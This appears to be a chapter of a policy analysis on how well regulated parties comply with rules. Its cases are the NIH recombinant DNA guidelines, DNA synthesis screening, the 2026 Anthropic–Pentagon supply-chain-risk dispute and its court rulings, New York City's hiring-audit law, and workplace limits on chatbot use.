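The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had used grants to govern risky biology half a century earlier. In 1974 a group of prominent biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. The following February, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its risk. An NIH committee turned this principle into guidelines, which NIH issued in 1976.

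The NIH guidelines set rules for containing and reviewing experiments, and Epstein and colleagues note that they call on each institution to set up a biosafety committee. The guidelines now apply to all recombinant DNA research at any institution that receives NIH support for such research, so a company-funded project at a university with that support must follow them too. The 2024 framework on DNA orders covered only purchases for federally funded projects, so it did not apply to a privately funded project in the same building.

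| Rule | What it covers | Companies with no federal research money | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines | All recombinant DNA research at an institution with NIH support for it | May follow voluntarily | In force |
| 2024 framework | DNA bought for federally funded projects | Outside | Replaced |
| 2026 policy | DNA bought by recipients of federal life sciences money | Outside | Full force in October 2027 |
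| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Screening by suppliers, including those with private customers | Inside | Not passed |

Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 to extend the NIH guidelines to companies, but passed none. NIH instead let companies register their projects voluntarily, and the leading drug and biotechnology firms generally said they followed the rules. NIH had no power to inspect a company it did not fund, so the evidence that they complied comes largely from the companies themselves.

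Scientists at funded institutions broke the rules several times in the early years. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier in its insulin research before NIH had certified it. In 1980 a researcher at the university's San Diego campus cloned a virus that the guidelines did not then allow scientists to clone. The same year Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant genes into two patients, in Israel and Italy, without his university's approval, and NIH later withdrew some of his funding. These cases came to light one by one, so they cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate.

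By the 1990s, the NIH guidelines also required researchers running gene therapy trials to report serious harm to patients promptly. After 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a University of Pennsylvania trial in 1999, NIH asked for the records of trials that used the same type of virus. Researchers had reported only 39 of 691 serious events as the rules required, less than 6 percent.

### Whether authorship produced the compliance

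Tyler's account of legitimacy would predict that scientists follow rules they had a say in writing. The NIH record partly fits this, since most laboratories accepted the guidelines and few violations became public. But universities also depended heavily on NIH money, and the guidelines soon became easier to follow. NIH relaxed them repeatedly from 1978 as the early fears faded, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments needed few special precautions.

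Authorship makes it harder to explain why companies followed the guidelines, which came mainly from academic scientists. Some company founders belonged to the same scientific circles, which may have helped. But companies also faced possible legislation, and in 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for the work.

The gene therapy figure is evidence against the idea that researchers kept complying with the guidelines because scientists had written them. In the 1990s the guidelines still came from a committee with many scientists on it, but the doctors running trials had mostly not taken part in the original bargain. Reporting is also paperwork, which few people feel a moral duty to complete.

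The DNA suppliers are a closer test, because they wrote their own rules. In 2006, after a Guardian reporter bought a fragment of smallpox DNA under an invented company name, seven firms formed a consortium to coordinate screening and head off badly designed laws, such as a 2004 act on smallpox that they feared could accidentally make them accomplices to a crime. The consortium eventually became inactive because it relied on volunteers. Another industry group spent more than a year on a code of conduct. In 2009, two large manufacturers proposed a faster and cheaper method, but dropped it after critics called it less effective. Five firms then founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which still sets the industry's main screening standard.

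This arrangement seems to have worked for the firms that took part. Epstein and colleagues report that a 2015 study by the J. Craig Venter Institute found voluntary compliance with the federal guidance "pervasive", although even federally funded buyers did not have to require it of their suppliers. According to Mehta and Hopkins, the major suppliers commonly screened orders by 2024, while smaller ones did so inconsistently.

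One would expect this pattern if writing the rules made firms follow them, but also if large firms could spread the cost of screening over more orders and had more reputation to lose. Firms chose whether to join, and those already willing to screen were the most likely to join, so the pattern is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, announced an open letter in June asking Congress to make screening compulsory instead of relying on voluntary rules. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Suppliers that already pay for screening would gain from a law that made their competitors pay too, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that such a law could entrench the largest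 firms.

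## Government contracts and AI companies

The federal government also buys about $755 billion of goods and services a year, and companies that want to sell to it have to accept its terms. In early 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, refused one of those terms. The Pentagon declared the company a security risk and tried to cut it off from every firm that supplies the military. Two courts have since disagreed about whether that was lawful.

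### The government as a buyer

A grant pays a state to do its own work, such as building roads, and a condition like the drinking age gets the state to change its law. The government uses a contract to buy something for its own use, so most of the terms describe the product. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court reasoned that the government, like a private business, may choose its suppliers and set the terms on which it buys. The coercion limit probably doesn't apply to contracts with companies.

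Presidents can write many contract terms without Congress because a 1949 law lets them set purchasing policy to promote economy and efficiency. In 2021 President Biden used that law to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Three appeals courts kept the rule blocked and one upheld it before he ended it in 2023. The main objection was that the rule dealt with public health rather than purchasing. A requirement to test an AI system before an agency relies on it would be easier to defend because it concerns the product the government is buying.

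Under the 55 mph speed limit, states accepted the funding condition, but drivers had to obey the limit. A government AI contract avoids this weakness because the company that signs it also builds the model. If the model doesn't meet the contract's terms, the agency can reject it, end the contract or bar the company from future ones.

### What the AI rules ask of suppliers

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued two memoranda on AI, one about using it and one about buying it. The buying rules apply to most contracts that agencies have put out to bid since October 2025. Agencies must:

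- stop suppliers from training commercial models on the government's non-public data without its explicit consent;
- avoid dependence on one supplier, for example by making sure they can move their data and models elsewhere;
- favour AI products made in the United States;
- write contracts that let them test and monitor the riskiest systems.

The memorandum on use defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using these systems, though their AI officers can grant waivers. Agencies can meet these duties only if their suppliers cooperate.

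President Trump added a condition about content on July 23, 2025, in his order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles. The model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and its developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks these terms and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time pays for the removal of its model.

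OMB's December 2025 guidance told agencies to collect each supplier's acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, and instructions for users, and to make sure users can report answers that break the principles. It set no minimum score for models, so a supplier can satisfy much of the order with paperwork, and its compliance may be only token.

The memoranda do not cover national security systems, and the order allows exceptions for them. The military wrote its own rule about the restrictions that suppliers place on its use of AI. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

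### Terms that reach beyond the sale

The First Amendment limits what the government can demand of the private organisations it pays. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) the Supreme Court upheld, five to four, a rule that barred federally funded family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion or referring them for it. The Court reasoned that the government had chosen to pay for one activity and not another. A clinic could still offer abortion counselling in a separate programme with its own money.

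The Court reached the opposite result in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), striking down by six to two a requirement that groups receiving HIV/AIDS funding adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some of the groups worked with sex workers and feared that such a policy would drive those people away. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the funded programme. He placed the requirement in the second category because a group cannot profess a belief in its funded work and take the opposite position elsewhere. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that a government may pick partners who share its aims.

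Roberts conceded that the line between the two cases is "hardly clear", because a government can always describe its programme broadly enough to include the condition, but the extremes are clear enough. An agency can insist that the model it buys give politically neutral answers, much as the government could choose what the clinics did with its money. It would have a much weaker case for requiring the developer to change the chatbot it sells to everyone else, or to endorse the government's views on AI. A developer might still give all its customers the government's version because training two models is expensive, but that would be its own business decision, like a DNA supplier's decision to screen every order.

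Contractors also have some protection when they criticise the government. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), which involved a Kansas trash hauler who had criticised county officials, the Supreme Court held that a government generally may not end a contract in retaliation for such speech. Courts weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's interests as a buyer.

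### Two restrictions the Pentagon would not accept

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's work with intelligence and defence agencies, which had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its policy for military users permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The prohibitions existed only in the contract terms, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used the model.

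That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

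On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If he refused, the department would name Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with anyone affiliated with the military. Hegseth also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which he thought would let him compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

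Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose four-page memo justified the designation, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

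### What each side argued

The government's main argument was that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's lines. He also cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the appeal on the small news site Bot Mutiny, press reports connected the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use.

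In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argued that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for the military whenever it reserves control over lawful uses. Someone could support the designation for this reason without believing that Anthropic would sabotage anything. A commander planning an operation does have reason to care about this uncertainty, even if the supplier would raise its objection through lawyers.

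Anthropic replied that it had no way to interfere. Once the military has deployed a model, the company cannot access, alter or shut it down, and the military tests each new version before using it. The government offered no evidence against this, and eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Anthropic also said that the law did not fit, calling the label "one historically reserved for US adversaries" in a statement reported in Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Its lawyer told the appeals court that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

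### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. It filed both cases on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's measures. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

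| | Judge Lin, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 defence purchasing law | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Whose conduct can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Notice to the company | Should have come before the designation | Could come afterwards |
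| Result | Set aside | Upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael had cited the company's increasingly hostile manner in the press as part of the risk in his memo. No one had called the two restrictions a security problem in the two years they had been in force, and the idea of a supply-chain risk came up only after the argument became public. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

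Lin also held that the measures went well beyond a buyer's power to end a contract. Hegseth's announcement purported to stop even a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude in its accounts department. This resembles the condition the Supreme Court rejected in 2013 because it reached outside the funded work. Lin did not rely on that case. She reasoned that the government acts as a sovereign, not as a customer, when it makes a public example of one company to deter others. Government lawyers had already retreated from the announcement, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

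The D.C. Circuit's majority read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic has no kill switch, but pointed out that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and that the military cannot keep using an old version forever. They agreed that the company's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion.

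The difference in wording explains why one designation could fall and the other survive, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The wording does not explain why the courts disagreed about motive, but they were also reviewing different actions. Lin had to account for everything the government did, including the order to civilian agencies and the attempted boycott. The appeals court was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 law, which is much easier than a boycott to explain by a refused contract term.

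Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and malicious functions, so she read it as covering deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking the label. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar criticism in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

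On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the rehearing. The full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

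Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a presidential memo in June barred AI suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying any model that troops depend on unless the government approved. The memo addressed the danger Michael had described, and it covered every supplier without calling any of them a security risk. The Pentagon did not wait for the courts, and by September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

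### How much the Pentagon could withhold

Spread evenly, the $200 million agreement was worth at most $25 million a quarter. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, according to its securities filing of November 2, which Fortune reported. The agreement therefore came to

$25 million / $17 billion = 0.15 percent

of revenue, and the company earned the full two-year value in about 26 hours. When it signed the agreement a year earlier, quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion and the share was 1.8 percent.

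By contrast, South Dakota would have risked highway money worth up to about a tenth of its budget by refusing the 55 mph limit, a share more than 60 times as large as Anthropic's. The state would have had to raise taxes or cut other spending to replace the money, while Anthropic could sell Claude to other customers.

Hegseth's threat put much more revenue at risk than the contract was worth. Anthropic told the California court that a full ban could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, because defence contractors and their suppliers would drop Claude too. If that means at least $2 billion, it compares with annualised revenue of about $19 billion when Hegseth made the threat. The annualised figure is based on first-quarter revenue of about $4.7 billion, which the growth rates in the November filing imply.

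| Who faced the threat | Money at stake | Share of budget or revenue |
|---|---|---|
| South Dakota, speed limit | Nearly all federal highway money | Up to about 10% |
| Anthropic, losing the agreement | $25 million a quarter | 0.15% |
| Anthropic, full ban | At least $2 billion a year | About 10% |

The ban thus threatened roughly the share of Anthropic's revenue that the Supreme Court had found coercive when a state stood to lose it. Anthropic did not give in, although every state had done so on the speed limit. Its estimate of the loss may be too high, since the company was asking a court for help, and its later growth made the loss easier to bear. But Lin found that more than 100 business customers had contacted the company because they were worried about the label, and one partner with a contract worth millions a year had already switched to a competitor's model for its work with the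 Food and Drug Administration.

Hegseth did not need Anthropic to give in. He had told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. A buyer with several good suppliers can get the terms it wants even when its money matters little to each of them. A government that wanted stricter safety terms could do the same, as long as at least one strong developer accepted them.

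Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the ruling may also make other contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. That would go further than the California designation required, according to the government's lawyers. Virginia's legislators were similarly cautious when they shelved AI bills that the broadband order might not have covered.

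### Security promises that nobody checked

Anthropic was unusual in openly refusing a contract term. Defence contractors have more often accepted terms and then failed to comply, and their record on cybersecurity shows how well a similar promise about AI safety might be kept.

Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified military information had until the end of 2017 to meet 110 security requirements, such as encrypting data and using more than a password to log in. The contractors vouched for their own compliance. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined ten contractors and found that they did not consistently apply the requirements, including those for strong passwords and logging in.

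From late 2020 contractors had to report a score. A firm starts at 110 and loses one, three or five points for each requirement it has not met, so the lowest possible score is −203. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors by Merrill Research, 87 percent had scores below 70. CyberSheath, which paid for the survey, sells compliance services and so gains if contractors look unprepared, but the inspector general's findings also suggested that they were.

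Self-reported scores can also be far off. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired put the score at −142. According to the Justice Department, the company didn't correct its score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle a False Claims Act case.

Such a settlement deters firms only if they are likely to face one. If one non-compliant firm in 1,000 paid $4.6 million in a given year, the expected penalty would be $4,600 per firm. The Pentagon estimates that an outside assessment costs a small firm about $105,000 every three years, or $35,000 a year, and fixing the security problems costs more. A firm that thought only about money would sign the promise and risk the penalty, much as the driver on the interstate did.

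The Pentagon began planning outside checks of contractors' cybersecurity in 2019. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification began appearing in contracts on November 10, 2025, at first mostly with self-assessments. The published schedule set November 10, 2026 as the date when contracts would start requiring certification by an independent assessor. A contractor needs at least 88 of 110 points to receive a conditional certificate, and then has 180 days to fix what is missing.

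| Type of check | Firms the Pentagon expects it to cover | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 143,201 | 65% |
| Independent assessor | 76,598 | 35% |
| Government assessor | 1,487 | 1% |

Most firms will therefore still check themselves, though mainly those with less sensitive information. Contractors that need an independent assessment choose and pay the assessor, so assessors known to be strict may lose business. Certificates last three years, so about 25,500 firms will need an assessment each year once the system is running fully. If 100 assessment companies shared the work equally, each would have to complete about five a week.

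## Hiring audits in New York and workplace limits on chatbots

New York City has no list of the employers that must audit their hiring software for bias, whereas the Pentagon knows which contractors need a cybersecurity assessment because each has signed a contract. When researchers searched for audits from 391 employers in late 2023, they found 18 and could not tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law. Employers have a similar problem with their own staff, many of whom admit to using chatbots in ways that company policy forbids. Neither the audit law nor these company policies come with government money, so the only question here is whether people follow them.

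### What the hiring law requires

New York enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. It applies to software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must:

- hire an independent auditor to test it for bias every year;
- post a summary of the latest results on its website;
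- tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool, and what the tool assesses.

For each sex and race, the auditor divides the tool's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool passes 50 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of Black applicants, the "impact ratio" for Black applicants is 35/50 = 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the figure. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with unfair tools, which would lead employers to buy fairer ones.

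### A definition that employers apply to themselves

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in employment decisions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed this phrase in its 2023 rules. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment.

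Suppose two companies rank applicants with the same software. One gives the ranking 40 percent of the weight, the interview 30 percent and references 30 percent, so the law applies. The other gives the interview 40 percent and the ranking 30 percent, so it needs no audit, although the software is the same. Nobody outside the companies can see the weights, and a manager who reads the ranking before the interview may not know how much it influenced the decision.

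While the rule was still a draft, the law firm Proskauer told employers that the law probably did not cover a tool unless its output was the only or most significant factor in a decision. The research institute Data & Society objected to the narrow definition of covered tools in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*.

The law also makes employers responsible for the audits, though most of them rent their tools from vendors that train and maintain the models. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not a software company based elsewhere. An employer may therefore have to audit a system whose inner workings and training data it has never seen.

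### What 155 students found

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The searches ran from October 24 to November 9, 2023, about four months after enforcement began. Each took up to 30 minutes and covered the employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked the results and emailed the employers to ask for corrections, which turned up two more audits.

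| Employers | Checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers posted both documents. Students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages and did not always find what they were looking for. They often confused the audits with diversity reports and privacy notices.

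The sample probably overstates how often employers published audits. The researchers drew the 391 employers at random from a list of 511, which included 14 whose audits had already turned up in a pilot search. About 11 of those 14 would have ended up in the final sample, so perhaps seven of the 18 audits came from the other 380 employers, a rate of about 2 percent. Most employers on the list were companies that hire Cornell graduates, and practice may differ in shops or warehouses.

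### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

An employer without a posted audit may not use hiring software, or may give it too little weight for the law to apply. It may have sent its notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. It may have put its audit somewhere that a half-hour search would miss. Other employers may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit and be keeping it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An outsider can count the employers that comply, but cannot tell which of the rest are violating the law and which are not covered by it.

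The compliance rate depends on how many of the 267 employers with New York jobs used a covered tool. Assuming the 14 that posted audits all did, the rate was 5 percent if all 267 used one, about 21 percent if a quarter did, and 50 percent if only 28 did. Some of the 14 may not have used a covered tool, because some employers publish audits out of caution. One posted its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not apply to its tool. Researchers who measured speeds on 55 mph roads did not have this problem, because the limit applied to every car.

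Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 thought the law did not apply to them. This does not settle the matter, because they were judging their own case and the other employers did not reply. One company used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, which is a lawful way to avoid the audit. Nobody knows whether the people who replaced the software were fairer.

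The published results give more reason for suspicion. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the students began their search, one employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two areas. Employers with poor results may be hiding them, though employers who take audits seriously may also choose better tools.

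### What it costs to ignore the law

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. An employer that went a full year without an audit could owe up to

$1,500 × 365 = $547,500,

or more if the city counted each tool, vacancy or applicant as a separate violation, which the law leaves unclear. Job seekers cannot sue under it.

Suppose an audit costs $20,000 a year and the city would fine an employer the maximum for a full year without one. An employer that cares only about money will skip the audit if its chance of a fine is below 3.7 percent. A poor result raises that threshold, because publishing it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. In 2023 iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. If publishing a poor audit added a one in ten chance of a similar settlement, complying would cost $56,500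 on average, and the employer would skip the audit unless the chance of a fine exceeded 10 percent.

The actual chance has been far lower, because the city mostly waited for complaints. A rejected applicant rarely knows that software was involved, and almost never knows how much weight it had. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an AI-assisted local news story, reports that the department received two complaints about hiring tools in the two years to June 2025. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head at the time likewise told the City Council that there had been no significant number of complaints. She said the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law and preferred to educate employers first.

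### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The auditors made test complaints about hiring tools through 311, the city's help line, and 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, two consultants whose firm sells audit services, report in their post *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

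The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies and found at least 17 problems, where the department had found one. These involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. One company could account for several problems, so the figure does not mean that half of the 32 were breaking the law.

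All 32 companies had published an audit, because the department took their names from the Cornell study and a list by the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore missed employers that had published nothing, where the worst violations are likely to be. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But most test calls were misrouted and employers without published audits went unchecked, so the department would probably have seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance even if it existed.

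DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records and more help from the city's technology office. Citing limited resources, it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint.

Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively, while the state's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. The auditors must be right at least about public documents, since the department had reviewed the 32 companies without waiting for complaints. Finding out how much weight an employer gives to a score would require access to the employer's records or staff.

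### A stronger department and the same definition

Samuel Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026. In May he reported an authorised staff of 561, the largest in the department's history, although only 409 of those posts were filled. The enforcement cases he listed in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) included delivery apps, fast-food franchises and a car dealer, but none came under Local Law 144. That autumn he set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). By November the law firm WilmerHale was advising companies, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), to expect more aggressive enforcement and to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

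A bill from Council Member Julie Won would create an AI office inside the department to take complaints and recommend enforcement. It had seven sponsors in May. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Neither measure changes which employers need an audit. In July the city's website still listed the 2023 rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, as adopted.

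*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) compares New York's approach with two states' different approaches. Since January 2026, using AI in employment decisions has been a civil rights violation in Illinois if the effect is discriminatory. The law applies however much weight the employer gives the software, which closes New York's main loophole, but somebody still has to discover the discrimination. Employers must also tell employees that they use AI in these decisions, but in June the state postponed its rules on how to tell them.

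Connecticut's law takes effect in October 2027 and requires notices but no audits. It covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so employers will still have to judge whether the law applies to them. But courts hearing discrimination claims may consider an employer's efforts to test for bias. This gives employers a reason to keep evidence of testing, unlike in New York, where an employer with a poor audit has a reason to hide it.

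### Chatbots and company policy

Companies limit chatbot use mostly to keep confidential information out of other firms' systems and unchecked errors out of their own work. A worker can break the rules in seconds by pasting a client's contract into a public chatbot, and if the worker uses a personal phone, the employer has almost no way to notice. Many people commit small violations that are hard to detect, much as drivers did under the 55 mph limit.

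The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Of the more than 32,000 workers surveyed, 58 percent intentionally used AI at work, and a third used it at least weekly. TechInformed reported that nearly half admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, including putting sensitive information into public tools such as ChatGPT.

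The "nearly half" is easiest to read as a share of workers who use AI, since those who never use it cannot misuse it. That would mean about a quarter of all workers had broken a rule. If it were a share of all workers, roughly four in five AI users would have broken one.

The survey's Australian results, from the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), break the behaviour down further:

| What workers admitted | Share |
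|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without checking its accuracy | 57% |
| Presented AI-generated content as their own | 51% |
| Used AI in ways that contravene policies and guidelines | 44% |

Australians were also the most pessimistic about AI of any country surveyed, with only 30 percent believing that its benefits outweigh its risks, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Violations were still common, though the doubters and the users may have been largely different people. American drivers likewise told pollsters they supported the 55 mph limit while most of them exceeded it on rural interstates.

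These figures come from workers' own answers, and the likely errors go in both directions. Some people will hide a breach that could get them fired, even in an anonymous survey. Others may not know their employer's policy and may confess to something it allows. A person who once asked a chatbot to shorten an email counts the same as one who uploads customer records every day. Roadside counts could show how far off Americans' answers were when Gallup asked whether they observed the speed limit. The nearest equivalent for chatbots would be a company's records of visits to AI websites from its own computers, which would still miss use on phones.

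The survey is also nearly two years old. Many more people now use AI, and current systems can work through a company's files on their own instead of only answering questions. A single violation can therefore expose more than it could in 2024, and the share of workers who break the rules may have risen or fallen.

### Why an approved tool might beat a ban

The worker's calculation resembles the driver's. Suppose that pasting a document into a public chatbot saves half an hour, which the worker values at $15. Suppose also that the employer detects one such use in 10,000, and that being caught costs the worker $20,000 in lost pay and prospects. The expected penalty is

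$20,000 × 1/10,000 = $2,

so the worker uses the chatbot. The employer would have to catch one use in about 1,300 to change this.

Suppose the company supplies an approved chatbot that keeps its data private and saves 25 of the 30 minutes. Breaking the rule then saves the worker only five more minutes, worth $2.50, so catching one use in 8,000 is enough to remove the advantage. A ban with no approved alternative leaves the full 30-minute gain in place and relies entirely on detection. The numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever the approved tool is nearly as good as the forbidden one. If it is much worse, workers will go back to using the forbidden one on their phones.

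An employer also has mixed feelings about catching employees who break its chatbot rules. Almost half of the employees in the survey thought AI had increased revenue-generating activity, so a manager may be pleased with faster work and not ask how it was done. Police enforcing the 55 mph limit, by contrast, gained nothing when drivers arrived sooner.

An approved tool keeps the client's contract private, but it doesn't make workers check what the chatbot writes. More than half of the workers in the Australian results admitted relying on AI output without checking it. Company approval may even make this worse if workers take it as a guarantee of accuracy.

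There is little good evidence on how banning chatbots compares with supplying an approved one. A company could test this by giving an approved chatbot to a randomly chosen half of its departments for six months and keeping the ban in the rest. It could then compare visits to public AI sites and errors in finished work. Surveys alone cannot provide this evidence, because companies that supply good tools probably differ in many other ways from companies that ban chatbots.

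### Matching the remedy to the cause

Most of the reasons for breaking a rule that apply to drivers also apply to employers and office workers, but not equally.

| Cause | New York's hiring law | Company rules on chatbots | Remedy |
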